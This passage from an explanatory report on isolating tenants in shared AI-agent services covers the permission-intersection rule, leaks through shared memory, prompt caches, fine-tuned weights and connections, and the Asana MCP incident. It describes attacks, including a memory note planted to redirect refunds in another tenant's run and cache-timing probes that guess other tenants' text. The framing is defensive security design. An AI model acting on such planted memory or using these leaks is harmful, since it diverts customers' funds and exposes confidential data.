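The paper's overall figure of 76.75% is the plain average of these four rates. It is a poor guide to how often deletion would fail in practice, because the researchers caused the failures deliberately. But the causes are ordinary. The program sent its remote deletion request only once, so a lost connection could leave the data on the server.

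A failed deletion is particularly dangerous under the intersection rule. Each new session starts with a new contributor set, so if Grace's text survives in a cache or a file, it can influence a session whose set includes only Dana. The software should therefore keep Grace in the set until the server confirms that it has deleted her text.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a separate copy of a large model can cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Complete separation may also be stricter than necessary for departments of one firm, because human resources and finance staff often share some permissions that an intersection would preserve.

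### Shared parts that bypass the rule

Most providers share at least some of the system between tenants to save money. Each shared part can carry data or influence from one tenant to another without adding an author to the record. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, warns that malicious content can persist across tools, sessions or agents, for instance through shared files. It describes attacks as particularly hard to contain when they involve several tenants or servers.

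Long-term memory needs to be separated by tenant, just as documents do. If an agent saves "customers usually want refunds sent to a new account" after a run for one tenant and loads the note for another, the first tenant has influenced the agent's work for the second. The note contains no confidential data, so a leak filter would miss it.

A prompt cache is harder to recognise as a risk. When a model processes a text, it calculates many intermediate numbers, which a provider can store and reuse when another request begins with the same text. Reusing them saves money and makes the answer arrive sooner without changing it. A tenant could therefore send a guess at another tenant's confidential text and learn from the response time whether someone had recently sent the same words. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and cache attacks of this kind from their guarantee.

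Some research systems also reuse the stored numbers for requests that are similar but not identical. One tenant's text can then slightly change another tenant's answer, and the first tenant would not appear in a record of what the agent read. Zhang and colleagues criticise such systems for this reason. A provider can keep a separate cache for each tenant and share only the part that holds the provider's own standing instructions.

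Fine-tuned models are the hardest case. If a provider trains one model on support tickets from both Dana's firm and the hotel chain, people at both organisations influence everything it writes. Strictly, they are all contributors to every action, so the intersection of their permissions is empty whatever the agent reads. The recipient check also fails, because no employee of either tenant is allowed to read every training document. Filtering the context can't help, because the data is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

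A provider can instead train a small add-on, often called an adapter, for each tenant and combine it with a shared base model when that tenant makes a request. The provider then has to ensure that no request loads another tenant's adapter. The base model learned from text by millions of people, but the provider has to treat it as a trusted part of its own system, because otherwise no agent could act.

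Programs often keep database connections open for reuse, which can give one tenant another's rights. In the hotel system, for example, a reused connection may still hold the previous user's list of hotels. Baig and colleagues prevent this by opening a new connection for every request. Opening one takes about 0.6 seconds over their network, and they now think it may be better to reuse connections and reset the list each time.

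Logs and temporary storage are easy to overlook too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026) describes a flaw in Google's Agentspace, which gave predictable names to the storage areas for error logs and imported data. An attacker could create a storage area with the expected name before the customer first used the service, and the customer's data would go there. Google has fixed the flaw.

### The Asana incident

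The project-management software company Asana introduced an MCP server in early May 2025 so that customers could connect AI assistants to their data. Asana's *MCP Server* page warned that the server was an experimental beta. On 4 June the company found a bug that, according to its notice to customers, could have exposed information from one organisation to "other Asana MCP users". Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. The data could include task details, comments and uploaded files.

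UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes the notice, reports that no outside attacker caused the incident and that users could reach only the kinds of item their own permissions covered. The bug had been present for about a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. SANS's *NewsBites* reports that Asana switched the server off from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to it.

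The intersection rule would probably not have prevented this, because it depends on the record of who wrote each text, and an agent would have received that record from the same faulty server. If the server labels another organisation's task as the user's own, the software will look up the wrong person's permissions.

Security researchers have since found similar weaknesses in other AI services. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* describes flaws that would have let one customer of Dify's shared cloud service read another's private chats and preview its documents. According to SecurityBrief, one flaw was that Dify's tracing functions did not check the sender's tenant. In July 2026, The Hacker News' *Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* reported an already repaired flaw that could have let an outsider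 take over an organisation's account on the AI platform Writer. These reports describe what an attacker could have done, not known thefts.

### Separate the tenants, then apply the rule inside each one

A provider should normally give each run exactly one tenant. The user or ordinary software selects the tenant before the agent reads anything, and the token, document search, memory and cache are all limited to that tenant. The intersection rule then works inside the tenant as it does at the support desk. Separation stops Grace's text from reaching Dana's agent, but Farah and Eli can still influence the agent, and their permissions still determine what it may do.

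This arrangement also lets the software detect leaks between tenants. If Grace appears in the contributor set of a run for Dana's firm but has no guest account there, the separation has failed somewhere. The software should end the run and report the fault, because if it only refused the next action, the agent would still have Grace's text in its context and could repeat it to Dana.

Separate copies of the model are justified when it has been trained on a tenant's data, or when a contract or law requires them. If revealing that a document exists would cause harm, the tenant needs at least its own cache. Otherwise, tenants can share a base model, provided that nothing from one tenant's context remains when the model handles another's request.

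Intersecting tenants' permissions is useful only where they have deliberately given each other access, as with the shared project folder. For other jobs, the provider needs a form with a few checked fields or a grant that names both tenants, the action and its target. If neither can express the job, a person such as Hugo has to read both tenants' messages and decide what to do.
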